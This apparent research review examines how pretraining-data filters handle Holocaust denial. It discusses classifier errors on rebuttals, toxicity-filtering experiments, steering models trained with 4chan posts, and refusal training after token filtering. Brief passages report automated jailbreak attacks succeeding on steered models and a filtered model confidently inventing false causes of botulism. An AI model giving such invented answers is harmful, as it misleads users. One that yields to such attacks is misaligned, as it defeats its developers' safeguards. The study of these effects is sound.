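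The same researchers ran a second test on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, which is more relevant to Holocaust denial because the claims were untrue but not necessarily abusive. GPT-4 labelled 10% of the rebuttals to these claims as misinformation, while an older classifier trained to detect fake news labelled 98%. The older classifier was responding to the topic rather than to what the text said about it.

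GPT-4 misjudged 25% of the rebuttals that contained quotation marks, but only 10% of those that didn't. It also made fewer mistakes when a rebuttal used strong words such as "fake" or "lies". A filter that makes the same errors might therefore be more likely to remove a museum page that quotes a denier exactly and then calmly sets out the evidence than an angry post that calls him a liar.

Prompting can partly fix the problem. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. Its false alarm rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. These results are for old models, and current ones probably do better. But developers rarely filter a pretraining corpus with the best available model, because running it on every page would cost too much.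 The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested also flagged too much counterspeech.

### Classifiers for topic and intent

A topic classifier judges what a document is about. That suits weapons research, where developers want to remove accurate accounts of dangerous methods. It is the wrong tool for Holocaust denial, because a model needs accurate accounts to rebut it. A classifier that removed everything about the Holocaust would delete testimony and debunking pages along with denial essays.

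A filter that judges intent checks whether a document argues for denial. This is the only approach that could remove the polite essay and reliably keep the fact-check, but it requires a model that understands the text fairly well. Developers can avoid some of the compute this takes by having a large model label a sample and training a small classifier to imitate it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for mathematics, code and science. The company started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion after removing exact duplicates. It trained three lightweight classifiers to score every page, and refined them on examples where they disagreed with larger models used as judges.

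That method isn't specific to science, so a developer could build a denial classifier the same way and include the distinction between use and mention in the judge's instructions. The small classifier would probably miss some distinctions that the judge makes. It would make the most errors on essays that never state their conclusion and only raise doubts about typhus figures or the capacity of crematoria. If a history book reprints a denial pamphlet, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the pamphlet or delete the history along with it, which is one reason to consider filtering passages or single tokens.

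### Quality filters

Developers also use quality filters to remove text that looks badly written or uninformative. These filters delete far more than the ones that target hate. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality classifiers, one to favor pages resembling Wikipedia and one to favor pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The quality classifiers removed 11% to 45% of the sentences that named people, while each toxicity classifier removed less than 1%.

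The quality filters did a poor job of removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful. The Wikipedia-based filter kept more than 90% of them. Neither result is about denial, but a denialist essay with footnotes and an encyclopedic tone would be more likely to pass such filters than a transcript of an elderly survivor speaking from memory.

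Reflection found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of its carefully selected web data on mathematics, code and science. It therefore separated those subjects first and wrote different rules for each. Developers could protect Holocaust history the same way, by setting aside pages from museums, archives and trials before the general filters run.

### What human readers would keep

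The tests so far compare filters with existing labels. In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit in which they instead asked people what they would delete. The researchers ran Common Crawl sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin through four pretraining filters: the Shutterstock and HateBase lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

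Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the first figure can't be applied to all filtered text. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions. Even so, the high percentages suggest that these filters delete a lot of text that people would want to keep.

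The audit shows that some hate speech passed all four filters, but it doesn't establish how much. Among the text that passed, one guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning. But the students disagreed with most of the guardrails' judgments, so many of those sentences may have been harmless.

The students could also explain their decisions. In the hate category, they cited hate speech or discrimination 14 times as a reason to remove a sentence, and first-person testimony 16 times as a reason to keep one. This testimony is the closest the audit comes to a survivor's account. The audit did not study Jews or the Holocaust, so its percentages do not carry over to denial. But a filter for denial would probably also react to a word regardless of who is speaking.

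Researchers have known about this side effect for years, and Stranisci and colleagues cite two studies of it from 2021. Dodge and colleagues showed that blocklists like the one used to build C4 removed non-pornographic writing by gay people and sex educators. Xu and colleagues found that filtering out text with a minority's identity terms can make a model worse at handling that group's language. The new audit found the same pattern among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The Shutterstock list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

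The errors of Google's moderation service suggest that the comparable loss for Jews would include ordinary writing about Jewish life. That loss would matter for rebuttal too, because the population studies and local histories that contradict deniers describe prewar communities, and a model needs to know something about those communities to use this evidence.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a corpus contains 10,000 denial documents and 200,000 documents on Holocaust history. A filter catches 90% of the denial documents and wrongly removes 3% of the history. It deletes 9,000 denial documents and 6,000 history documents, so two in every five deletions are mistakes. That leaves 1,000 denial documents and 194,000 on history. Denial falls from 1 document for every 20 on history to 1 for every 194.

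Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on which 6,000 history documents the filter deletes. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 history documents are debunking pages. If the filter's mistakes are spread evenly, it deletes 300 of those pages. If the mistakes all fall on debunking pages, because those repeat the deniers' claims, it deletes 6,000. The error rate for history as a whole is 3% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure wouldn't notice the loss of 60% of the pages that pair a denial claim with an answer.

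Even in the bad case, the filtered corpus would contain four debunking pages for every denial document, up from one to one before filtering. A developer might reasonably accept that result if a model learns mainly from the balance between the two. But losing 6,000 debunking pages would be serious if the model needs many examples of each particular claim and its refutation.

A toxicity filter would do much worse. Suppose it caught a quarter of the denial documents, roughly the share of hateful ToxiGen statements that Perspective caught, and had the same 3% error rate on history documents. It would delete 2,500 denial documents and 6,000 history documents, leaving 1 denial document for every 26 on history. Most of the remaining denial documents would be politely worded.

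### What developers disclose

Few measurements exist of how much Holocaust denial pretraining filters remove or miss. C4's developers released filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can compare the two and count the pages from known denial or white-supremacist sites. Outsiders can't do this for a closed corpus. Published counts of hate speech are only a partial substitute. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that Luccioni and Viviano (2021) looked for hate speech in Common Crawl, but a count like theirs would miss politely worded denial.

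Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked 55 technical reports on language models and training data for what developers say about filtering for harm. They found no mention of harm filtering in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. Google's report on Gemini mentions safety filtering based on the company's own policies. Its report on Gemma, a smaller open model, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but doesn't give the criteria. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that developers are becoming less open and now put more effort into safety measures after pretraining.

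Accounts of how Meta filtered Llama 3's pretraining data differ. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected toxic text but didn't remove it, and used the information later. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite the Llama 3 report for the practice of removing sites with unsafe or adult content. Both accounts could be true if Meta removed whole sites but kept toxic passages from others.

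More recent disclosures can be very detailed about other steps without explaining what the harmful-content filters remove. Reflection gives the number of web pages it started with and explains how it chose its quality rules, but in its overview of safety work it states only that it filtered harmful content and personal information from the pretraining data. A reader can't tell whether a politely written essay denying the Holocaust would count as harmful.

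### The censorship objection

A filter that can identify documents by their arguments could also help a government remove arguments it dislikes. Ball and Hackemann raise this objection to AI safety methods in general. They consider pretraining filters difficult to misuse because it requires a lot of computing power and access to the whole training process, but they rate the effects as deeper than those of any later intervention.

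Ball and Hackemann's main example is China. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has been developing a corpus of approved text for training. Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the government's influence over the Chinese text available for training.

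A state that denies a genocide could train an intent classifier to delete survivors' testimony and historians' work about it, on the grounds that they distort the nation's history. Users would have trouble noticing, because a chatbot with no data on the event may just give a short, vague answer, whereas a refusal would at least reveal that someone had set a limit.

This is a good argument for watching how companies use filters, but a weak one for keeping denial text. Censors already have keyword lists and classifiers, and would still have them if every other developer stopped filtering denial. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They count a use as misuse if it violates human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Deleting testimony to protect a government's reputation meets both criteria, but leaving denial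 pages out of a training corpus meets neither, because the pages stay online and the evidence about the Holocaust stays in the corpus.

A censor would also claim to be removing falsehoods, and outsiders can check such a claim only if they know what the developer removed and why. A developer that filtered denial could publish its definition of denial, the filter's error rates on testimony and debunking pages, and a sample of the deleted documents for historians to inspect. The sample would also show whether the filter had deleted rebuttals.

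## How toxicity filtering changes detection and generation

The claim that filtering makes a model worse at recognising harmful text comes mainly from one set of experiments. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. They varied the corpus's age or sources for some models and removed toxic documents for others.

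Later papers tend to cite the result in one line. Stranisci and Hardmeier say that filtering made models worse at classifying toxicity, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mentions a drop in question answering as well. Both summaries correctly report a decline, but neither gives the size of the losses, most of which were small.

### How Longpre and colleagues measured the effect

The experiments used two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 consists of web pages, and the usual word-list filter was not applied, so pages with obscene words remained. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code, research papers and web pages. The researchers scored every document with Perspective, deleted those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The thresholds ranged from 0.95, which left 98% of C4, to 0.3, which left 61%. Perspective's documentation recommended values between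 0.3 and 0.9, so a developer could plausibly have chosen nearly any of the thresholds tested.

A document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged it, even if a person would not have objected to it. Many of the flagged documents were probably not hateful. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile, and they also scored well for quality.

To measure detection, Longpre and colleagues used three sets of short texts that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. Social Bias Frames covers offensive remarks and stereotypes, and ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minorities. DynaHate contains posts written to fool hate-speech classifiers, and the researchers tested two rounds of it separately. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training examples for 10,000 steps, then tested it on examples not used in training. All the models had the same fine-tuning, so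 any systematic difference between them came from pretraining. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary task training did not make up for the text missing from pretraining.

The detection score is the percentage of the time a model rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

The researchers measured toxic output without fine-tuning the models. They gave each model sentence openings, generated 25 continuations of each, and recorded how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They also used prompts that named a gender, race or religion.

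### How much detection the filtered models lost

The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents deleted | C4 kept | Detection | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
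| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

Deleting a quarter of C4 lowered detection scores by less than 2%. Only the strictest filter lowered them noticeably more, mostly on one benchmark.

| Benchmark | C4, unfiltered | C4, threshold 0.5 | C4, threshold 0.3 | Pile, unfiltered | Pile, threshold 0.3 |
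|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 75.6 | 84.1 | 81.3 |

In DynaHate's fourth round, the strictest C4 filter raised the share of pairs the model misranked from about 16% to 24%, an increase a moderation team would notice. On ToxiGen, the same filter lowered performance by less than one point. The strictest Pile filter kept about the same proportion of text as the strictest C4 filter, but average performance fell by only 2.7%.

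Some of these differences could be chance, because training a model is expensive and the researchers could not repeat their experiments. They report scores for unfiltered C4 again in a comparison of quality filters, where the Social Bias Frames score is 93.1 instead of 91.2, so a two-point gap on a single benchmark means little. The average of the four scores looks steadier, since the two unfiltered results differ by only about 0.1 points. That average fell each time the threshold dropped, on both corpora. Filtering probably weakened detection slightly, but the 5.2% loss comes from a single model, and the Pile results don't show a drop that large.

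### Whether the models simply had less to read

A model trained on 61% of a corpus might be worse at many things because it had less training data, whatever the missing 39% contained. Longpre and colleagues say this may explain the losses in question answering.

The loss of training text is a less convincing explanation for the change in detection. A quality filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites removed more than half of C4, yet detection improved by 1.8%. The researchers also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing code and mathematics cut 19% of the text and left detection almost unchanged. Removing books cut only 7% but lowered detection by 1.3%, and removing web pages popular on Reddit, also 7%, lowered it by 1.5%. Books and web pages contained the most text that Perspective rated as toxic, so the kind of text removed seems to matter more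 than the amount.

For question answering, the cause is harder to identify. The quality filter raised those scores slightly too, which shows that a smaller corpus is not always worse. But that filter mostly removed text of little use, so a fairer comparison would be a model trained on a random 61% of C4.

Rebutting Holocaust denial requires historical knowledge, so the question-answering results are relevant. At the strictest threshold, scores fell by 4.4% on questions based on web text and by 3.8% on those based on Wikipedia, but by only 0.3% on academic questions. But many of these tests supply a passage that contains the answer, so they measure reading comprehension as well as recall. A model could therefore score slightly lower without losing historical facts such as how many people the Nazis murdered at Treblinka.

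### Training on a higher share of toxic text

The inverse filter in the first table deleted the least toxic documents, which left a higher proportion of toxic text. The model trained on the remaining documents scored highest on every detection benchmark in the C4 toxicity comparison. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to developers who want a model to identify toxic language.

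The gain was modest, and part of it may be due to chance. On Social Bias Frames, the inverse-filtered model scored 93.2, two points above the unfiltered model in the same comparison but only 0.1 above the 93.1 in the repeated result. The strictest quality filter averaged 90.3 on detection, against 90.1 for the inverse filter, so better detection doesn't necessarily require deliberately favouring toxic documents. However, the quality filter also raised toxic output by 9.6%, so it too may have left a higher proportion of toxic text.

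Copying this approach for Holocaust denial would mean deleting the least toxic documents to give denial a larger share of the corpus. Those documents probably include many reference works and calmly written histories, which a model needs to rebut denial.

### What filtering did to toxic output

Filtering had a much larger effect on what the models wrote. When models generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, the one trained on unfiltered C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of prompts, compared with 19.8% for the most heavily filtered model. For prompts that were already toxic, the figure fell from 84.6% to 55.0%. The strictest filter on the Pile had a smaller effect, cutting toxic output by 31% on average.

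On C4, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and reduced detection by less than 2%. A developer might well choose to filter based on these numbers alone. Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritizing detection instead, because developers have other ways to curb toxic output after pretraining, such as training a model to follow instructions. The detection loss remained after fine-tuning, which gives their recommendation some support. They also cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered with Perspective and found that screening a model's output with a classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data did.

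According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also left toxic text in the pretraining data for its widely used family of models, partly because doing so might help with later tasks such as hate-speech detection. It also wanted to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. Meta did not train a filtered version for comparison, so its decision is not evidence that keeping toxic text helps with those tasks.

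The drop in toxic output is also less informative than it looks, because Perspective was used both to choose which documents to delete and to score the models' output. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They argue that using the same tool at both stages rewards its errors, since a model that learns the tool's blind spots scores well.

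Toxicity scoring can miss Holocaust denial. When Mihaljević and Steffen tested the sentence "The Holocaust did not happen", it scored 0.15 or less for toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack. A model that completed every prompt with that sentence would have counted as non-toxic in this experiment, so the 52% fall in toxic output is not evidence that the filtered models would deny the Holocaust less often.

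### Why the result may not carry over to denial

With scores that low, even a threshold of 0.3 would have kept the sentence. If other politely worded denial scores similarly, the strictest filter deleted very little of it while deleting 39% of C4, which would have raised denial's share of the remaining text by up to 64%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Unless the researchers split long pages into pieces, a denial essay with a polite opening would have passed the filter regardless of what followed.

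Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of removing rude, obscene and openly hateful text, so their filtered models were probably trained on about as much politely worded Holocaust denial as the unfiltered ones.

The tests are also a poor measure of a model's ability to rebut denial. Their labels record whether a text is offensive or hateful, and a false claim about death certificates may be neither. A model could score well on all four tests without knowing that the 271,000 figure is wrong. The researchers also capped the texts at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is enough for a social media post but not for a pamphlet whose argument runs over several pages.

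Two reviews make much the same distinction as O'Brien and colleagues did between precise knowledge and propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering has not built durable safeguards for niche scientific topics either.

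This is consistent with the halving of toxic output that Longpre and colleagues measured. They tested base models on ordinary prompts, with nobody trying to undo the filtering, whereas the claims about durability concern models that are trained further or deliberately attacked. A filter can make a model less toxic by default without making toxic output hard to elicit.

Both reviews give reason to doubt that filtering alone would reliably stop a model from producing Holocaust denial, because denial is a small topic and a model's readiness to side with deniers is a behaviour. If a model can easily pick up or infer what a narrow filter removed, it may also keep most of its ability to recognise denial. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open how filtering affects harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Making and rebutting denial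 arguments may be another such pair.

### How large the loss for denial could be

A filter aimed at denial could weaken recognition more than a toxicity filter did, because denial is much rarer than abuse. Rudeness is so common online that even the most heavily filtered C4 training data must have contained plenty of mild hostility, from which the model could learn something about insults. A code such as "271k" appears in relatively few documents, and a precise filter could remove nearly all the posts that use it. In the DynaHate results, detection fell furthest on posts that people had written to get past a classifier. Coded denial may be vulnerable too, because people use codes partly to evade classifiers.

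The fine-tuning may also have hidden part of the loss from filtering. Each model was fine-tuned on a large set of labelled examples, whereas a chatbot usually has to recognise a denial claim mid-conversation without such training. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings would also hold for models that are only prompted, but they did not test this. If fine-tuning made up for some of the missing text, a model that was only prompted would show a larger deficit.

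A denial filter would delete a tiny fraction of a corpus, so it would remove much less general knowledge than a filter that deletes 39%. If it classified intent accurately, it would also keep debunking pages that quote deniers' claims. Filtering barely changed scores on ToxiGen, the closest of the benchmarks to polite denial.

A model can also check a denial claim, unlike an insult, against history. An account of the killing centres contradicts the claim that the Nazis gassed nobody, whereas an encyclopedia doesn't explain why a new slur is offensive. A model that has learned the history could use it to recognise many denial claims that were not in its training data.

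It is unclear what would happen in larger models. The only direct comparison of model sizes in the same paper concerns the age of the data. Each year between the date of the pretraining text and the date of the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.08 for the 20-million-parameter models. The larger models depended more on the exact contents of their training data. Rathi and Radford's filtering also worked better on larger models across a hundredfold range of scale, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally. But a larger model also learns more history and is better at drawing inferences from it, and today's chatbots are far larger than anything Longpre and colleagues trained.

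Filtering out denial text would probably have little effect on a model's ability to recognise a plain statement that the Holocaust did not happen. It is more likely to weaken recognition of codes, in-jokes and obscure variants. A developer who found such a gap could probably repair it. Rathi and Radford report that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, and infer that a developer could later train the missing material back in with reasonable effort. They worked with medical text, and a small set of annotated codes should take much less effort to add.

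### The lack of a replication

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the detection experiment with larger models or a different filter. An exact repeat is no longer possible because Google's Jigsaw unit retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 could therefore remove quite different documents from one year to the next.

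Perspective API was due to stop handling access requests in February 2026 and to close ten months later. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use that archive to study how Perspective behaved, but not to filter a new corpus.

The closest later experiments address different questions. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* mixes posts from the forum 4chan into C4 to test whether training on more toxic text makes a model easier to steer away from producing it. Wang and colleagues leave risky text in the training data but do not train the model to produce it.

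## Whether exposure makes a model easier to control later

Developers can still change a model's behavior after pretraining, including by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. Filtering the pretraining data could be a bad choice if it made this later work harder, even if it also made the base model less toxic. The results of two experiments on this question seem to conflict. In one, adding posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made toxic output easier to suppress. In the other, removing medical text made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions.

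### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added 4chan posts that made up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

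The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the models trained on more 4chan text did not lose any ordinary text. Such a loss could explain some of the declines that Longpre and colleagues measured. But the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, and no comparison model was trained on extra posts from a politer forum. Some of the effects could therefore come from informal conversation rather than toxicity.

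Adding 4chan text barely changed the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models also became steadily better at labelling ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless, with only four worked examples in the prompt. Longpre and colleagues tested detection only after fine-tuning, so this is some evidence that toxic text also helps a model that is only prompted.

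### Entangled features

The experiment builds on the common finding that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A model has more concepts to store than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the directions for toxicity and anatomy are close together, pushing the activations away from toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about anatomy.

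The researchers define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other feature j

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies along the same line as another.

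The experiment used a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, which came from three artificial sources of text with four sequences each. Even if the 12 directions were spaced as evenly as possible, the highest entanglement would be at least 0.43. In the trained models, the typical value was about 0.8. When one source supplied little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

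By analogy, a model that has read little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with those for unrelated ideas. That is plausible, but the toy features were arbitrary sequences, whereas a denial essay and a history book discuss the same events in much the same words.

To check the idea in the real models, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a text is toxic. They used 8,960 ToxiGen statements to train one probe for each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan text than on the model trained with none, but only by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more because steering works through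 those heads.

### Toxicity before and after steering

Steering means shifting the activations of chosen heads while the model writes. The researchers steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. They used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

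| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan text in the training data went from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose again but stayed below the level of the steered model trained on no 4chan text.

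The last column shows how much steering damaged the model's general ability to predict text, with a higher loss meaning more damage. At the strongest setting, the 4chan model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave less toxic text on both tests than medium steering of the clean model, and did less damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, and gave text that was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Exposure therefore clearly helped under weak steering, but its benefit under stronger steering depended on the test.

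Plain instructions also worked better after exposure. A prompt asking for respectful, unbiased output left the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score at 31 but cut the 4chan model's from 46 to 25. The advantage was much smaller after fine-tuning on example answers, with ToxiGen scores of 39.3 without 4chan text and 37.6 with 10%. It was larger after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, with scores of 38.9 and 27.5.

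The researchers also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. Under strong steering, 46% of attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the model with 10% 4chan text. The difference, 15 attacks out of 200, could be due to chance.

### How much Holocaust denial the posts contained

The 4chan posts came from /pol/, the site's "Politically Incorrect" board. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues published 134.5 million of them, written between June 2016 and November 2019, in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Training on these posts may be the closest any experiment of this kind has come to training a model on Holocaust denial.

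Hostility to Jews is widespread on the board. When Papasavva and colleagues sorted each year's posts into topics, a slur for Jews was among the leading words in all four years. Their software identified "Jews" as a named group in 963,398 posts, or 0.72%. That is probably an undercount, because Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues found the word "jew" in 3.0% of 67.4 million posts from the same board (*A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism*, 2018). They sampled 100 of the posts containing the word and judged 42 to be hateful.

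If that sample is typical, a little over 1% of the board's posts were hateful and contained the word. If those posts were of average length, they would make up about one in every 800 tokens in a corpus with 10% 4chan text. Posts that used a slur or a code instead of the word would add to this.

Neither study counted Holocaust denial in its training data, though there was almost certainly some. ISCA, an institute at Indiana University that studies antisemitism, searched five platforms for the word "Holocaust" on six days in October 2023. It found a higher concentration of denial on 4chan and Gab than on X or Truth Social. But ISCA ran its searches four years after the last post in the training data, and results for one word don't show how common denial was on the board as a whole.

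In addition, Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, although *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* treats them as almost completely toxic. The other posts were either harmless or hateful in ways that Perspective missed.

The researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in a model trained without 4chan text and in one trained with 25% 4chan text. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The name of the group and the insults occur together on /pol/, so the model may have learned to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use the method on Holocaust topics.

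Steering that model away from toxicity could make it less likely to mention Jews, a serious flaw in a model that has to explain the Holocaust. The researchers did not test for this. The problem may not be specific to 4chan text, since the clean model's list also includes the name of a group, "Gay".

### Removing medical text

Rathi and Radford removed text instead of adding it. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology and everything else. They compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical. Token filtering labels individual tokens and applies only to the medical ones. In one version, removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. In the other, loss masking, the model reads the token but does not learn to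 predict it.

Token filtering is more precise than document filtering because medical language turns up on most pages, and only about 23% contained no medical tokens. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but about half the tokens on those pages were unrelated to medicine. Deleting whole pages therefore removed a lot of harmless text and still left medical terms in the rest. For the largest models, document filtering reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 30 would, compared with 7,000 for token removal.

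A model can make up an answer when a filter removes its only source of a fact. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, with no indication that it lacked the information. A model trained without denial text would still have learned the history of the Holocaust, but it might well make up a meaning for an unfamiliar code such as "271k".

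### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions in a single sentence and to answer ordinary requests as usual. They repeated the training three times and tested the models on new questions. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one.

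The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions, so it had learned to refuse but not which requests to refuse. On an easier version of the task, in which the models had to produce one special token instead of writing out a refusal, it refused few ordinary requests and refused medical questions only slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal still did much better.

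The researchers had expected filtering to make refusal training harder, since a model would seem to need training on a subject to recognise it. Their explanation is that token removal leaves medical words almost untrained, so the model can refuse correctly just by detecting unfamiliar words in a question. This would also explain the trouble with document filtering, which left enough medical words in the remaining pages to make medical questions harder to distinguish from others.

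Two tests with linear probes support that account. In the first, which required distinguishing medical from non-medical tokens, the filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. In the second, which required distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, the token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models.

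### Telling denial from history

Holocaust denial and Holocaust history also share a subject, and both mention Auschwitz, gas chambers and the Red Cross. If a precise filter removed the denial, these words would still be familiar to the model because they appear so often in the histories. A developer therefore could not rely on unfamiliar words to teach the model which requests to decline.

Rathi and Radford make the same point about toxicity to reconcile their results with the 4chan experiment. Clean training text still contains most of the words in toxic posts, but in other contexts. The words alone don't show whether a sentence is toxic, so exposure to toxic sentences helps.

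The comparison between denial and branches of medicine is imperfect, however. Rathi and Radford removed text on both neurology and infectious disease, so their models knew little about either. A denial filter would remove the denial and keep the history. A closer medical parallel would be to delete pages that promote quack cures, keep the textbooks, and test whether the model could spot quackery. That model would at least have what it learned from the textbooks to check the claims against.

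The researchers ran the neurology test only on models of 61 million parameters, the smallest in their main experiments. The gap between medicine and other subjects narrowed with scale, so the gap in the neurology test may narrow too. The weakness also appeared only when they filtered tokens, whereas most developers would probably delete whole documents containing denial.

Denial is the harder case in one respect, though. A model can separate neurology from infectious disease by topic because their vocabularies differ. But a denial essay and a history may describe the same list of death certificates and differ only in the conclusion drawn from it. A model can tell them apart only if it has learned why the denier's conclusion is wrong.

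The medical experiment therefore doesn't show that a filtered model would confuse denial with history. It also gives little reassurance to a developer who wants to filter denial, because teaching a model to refuse a whole subject missing from its training data is far easier than teaching it to refuse only the false claims within a subject it knows.

### Why the two experiments disagree

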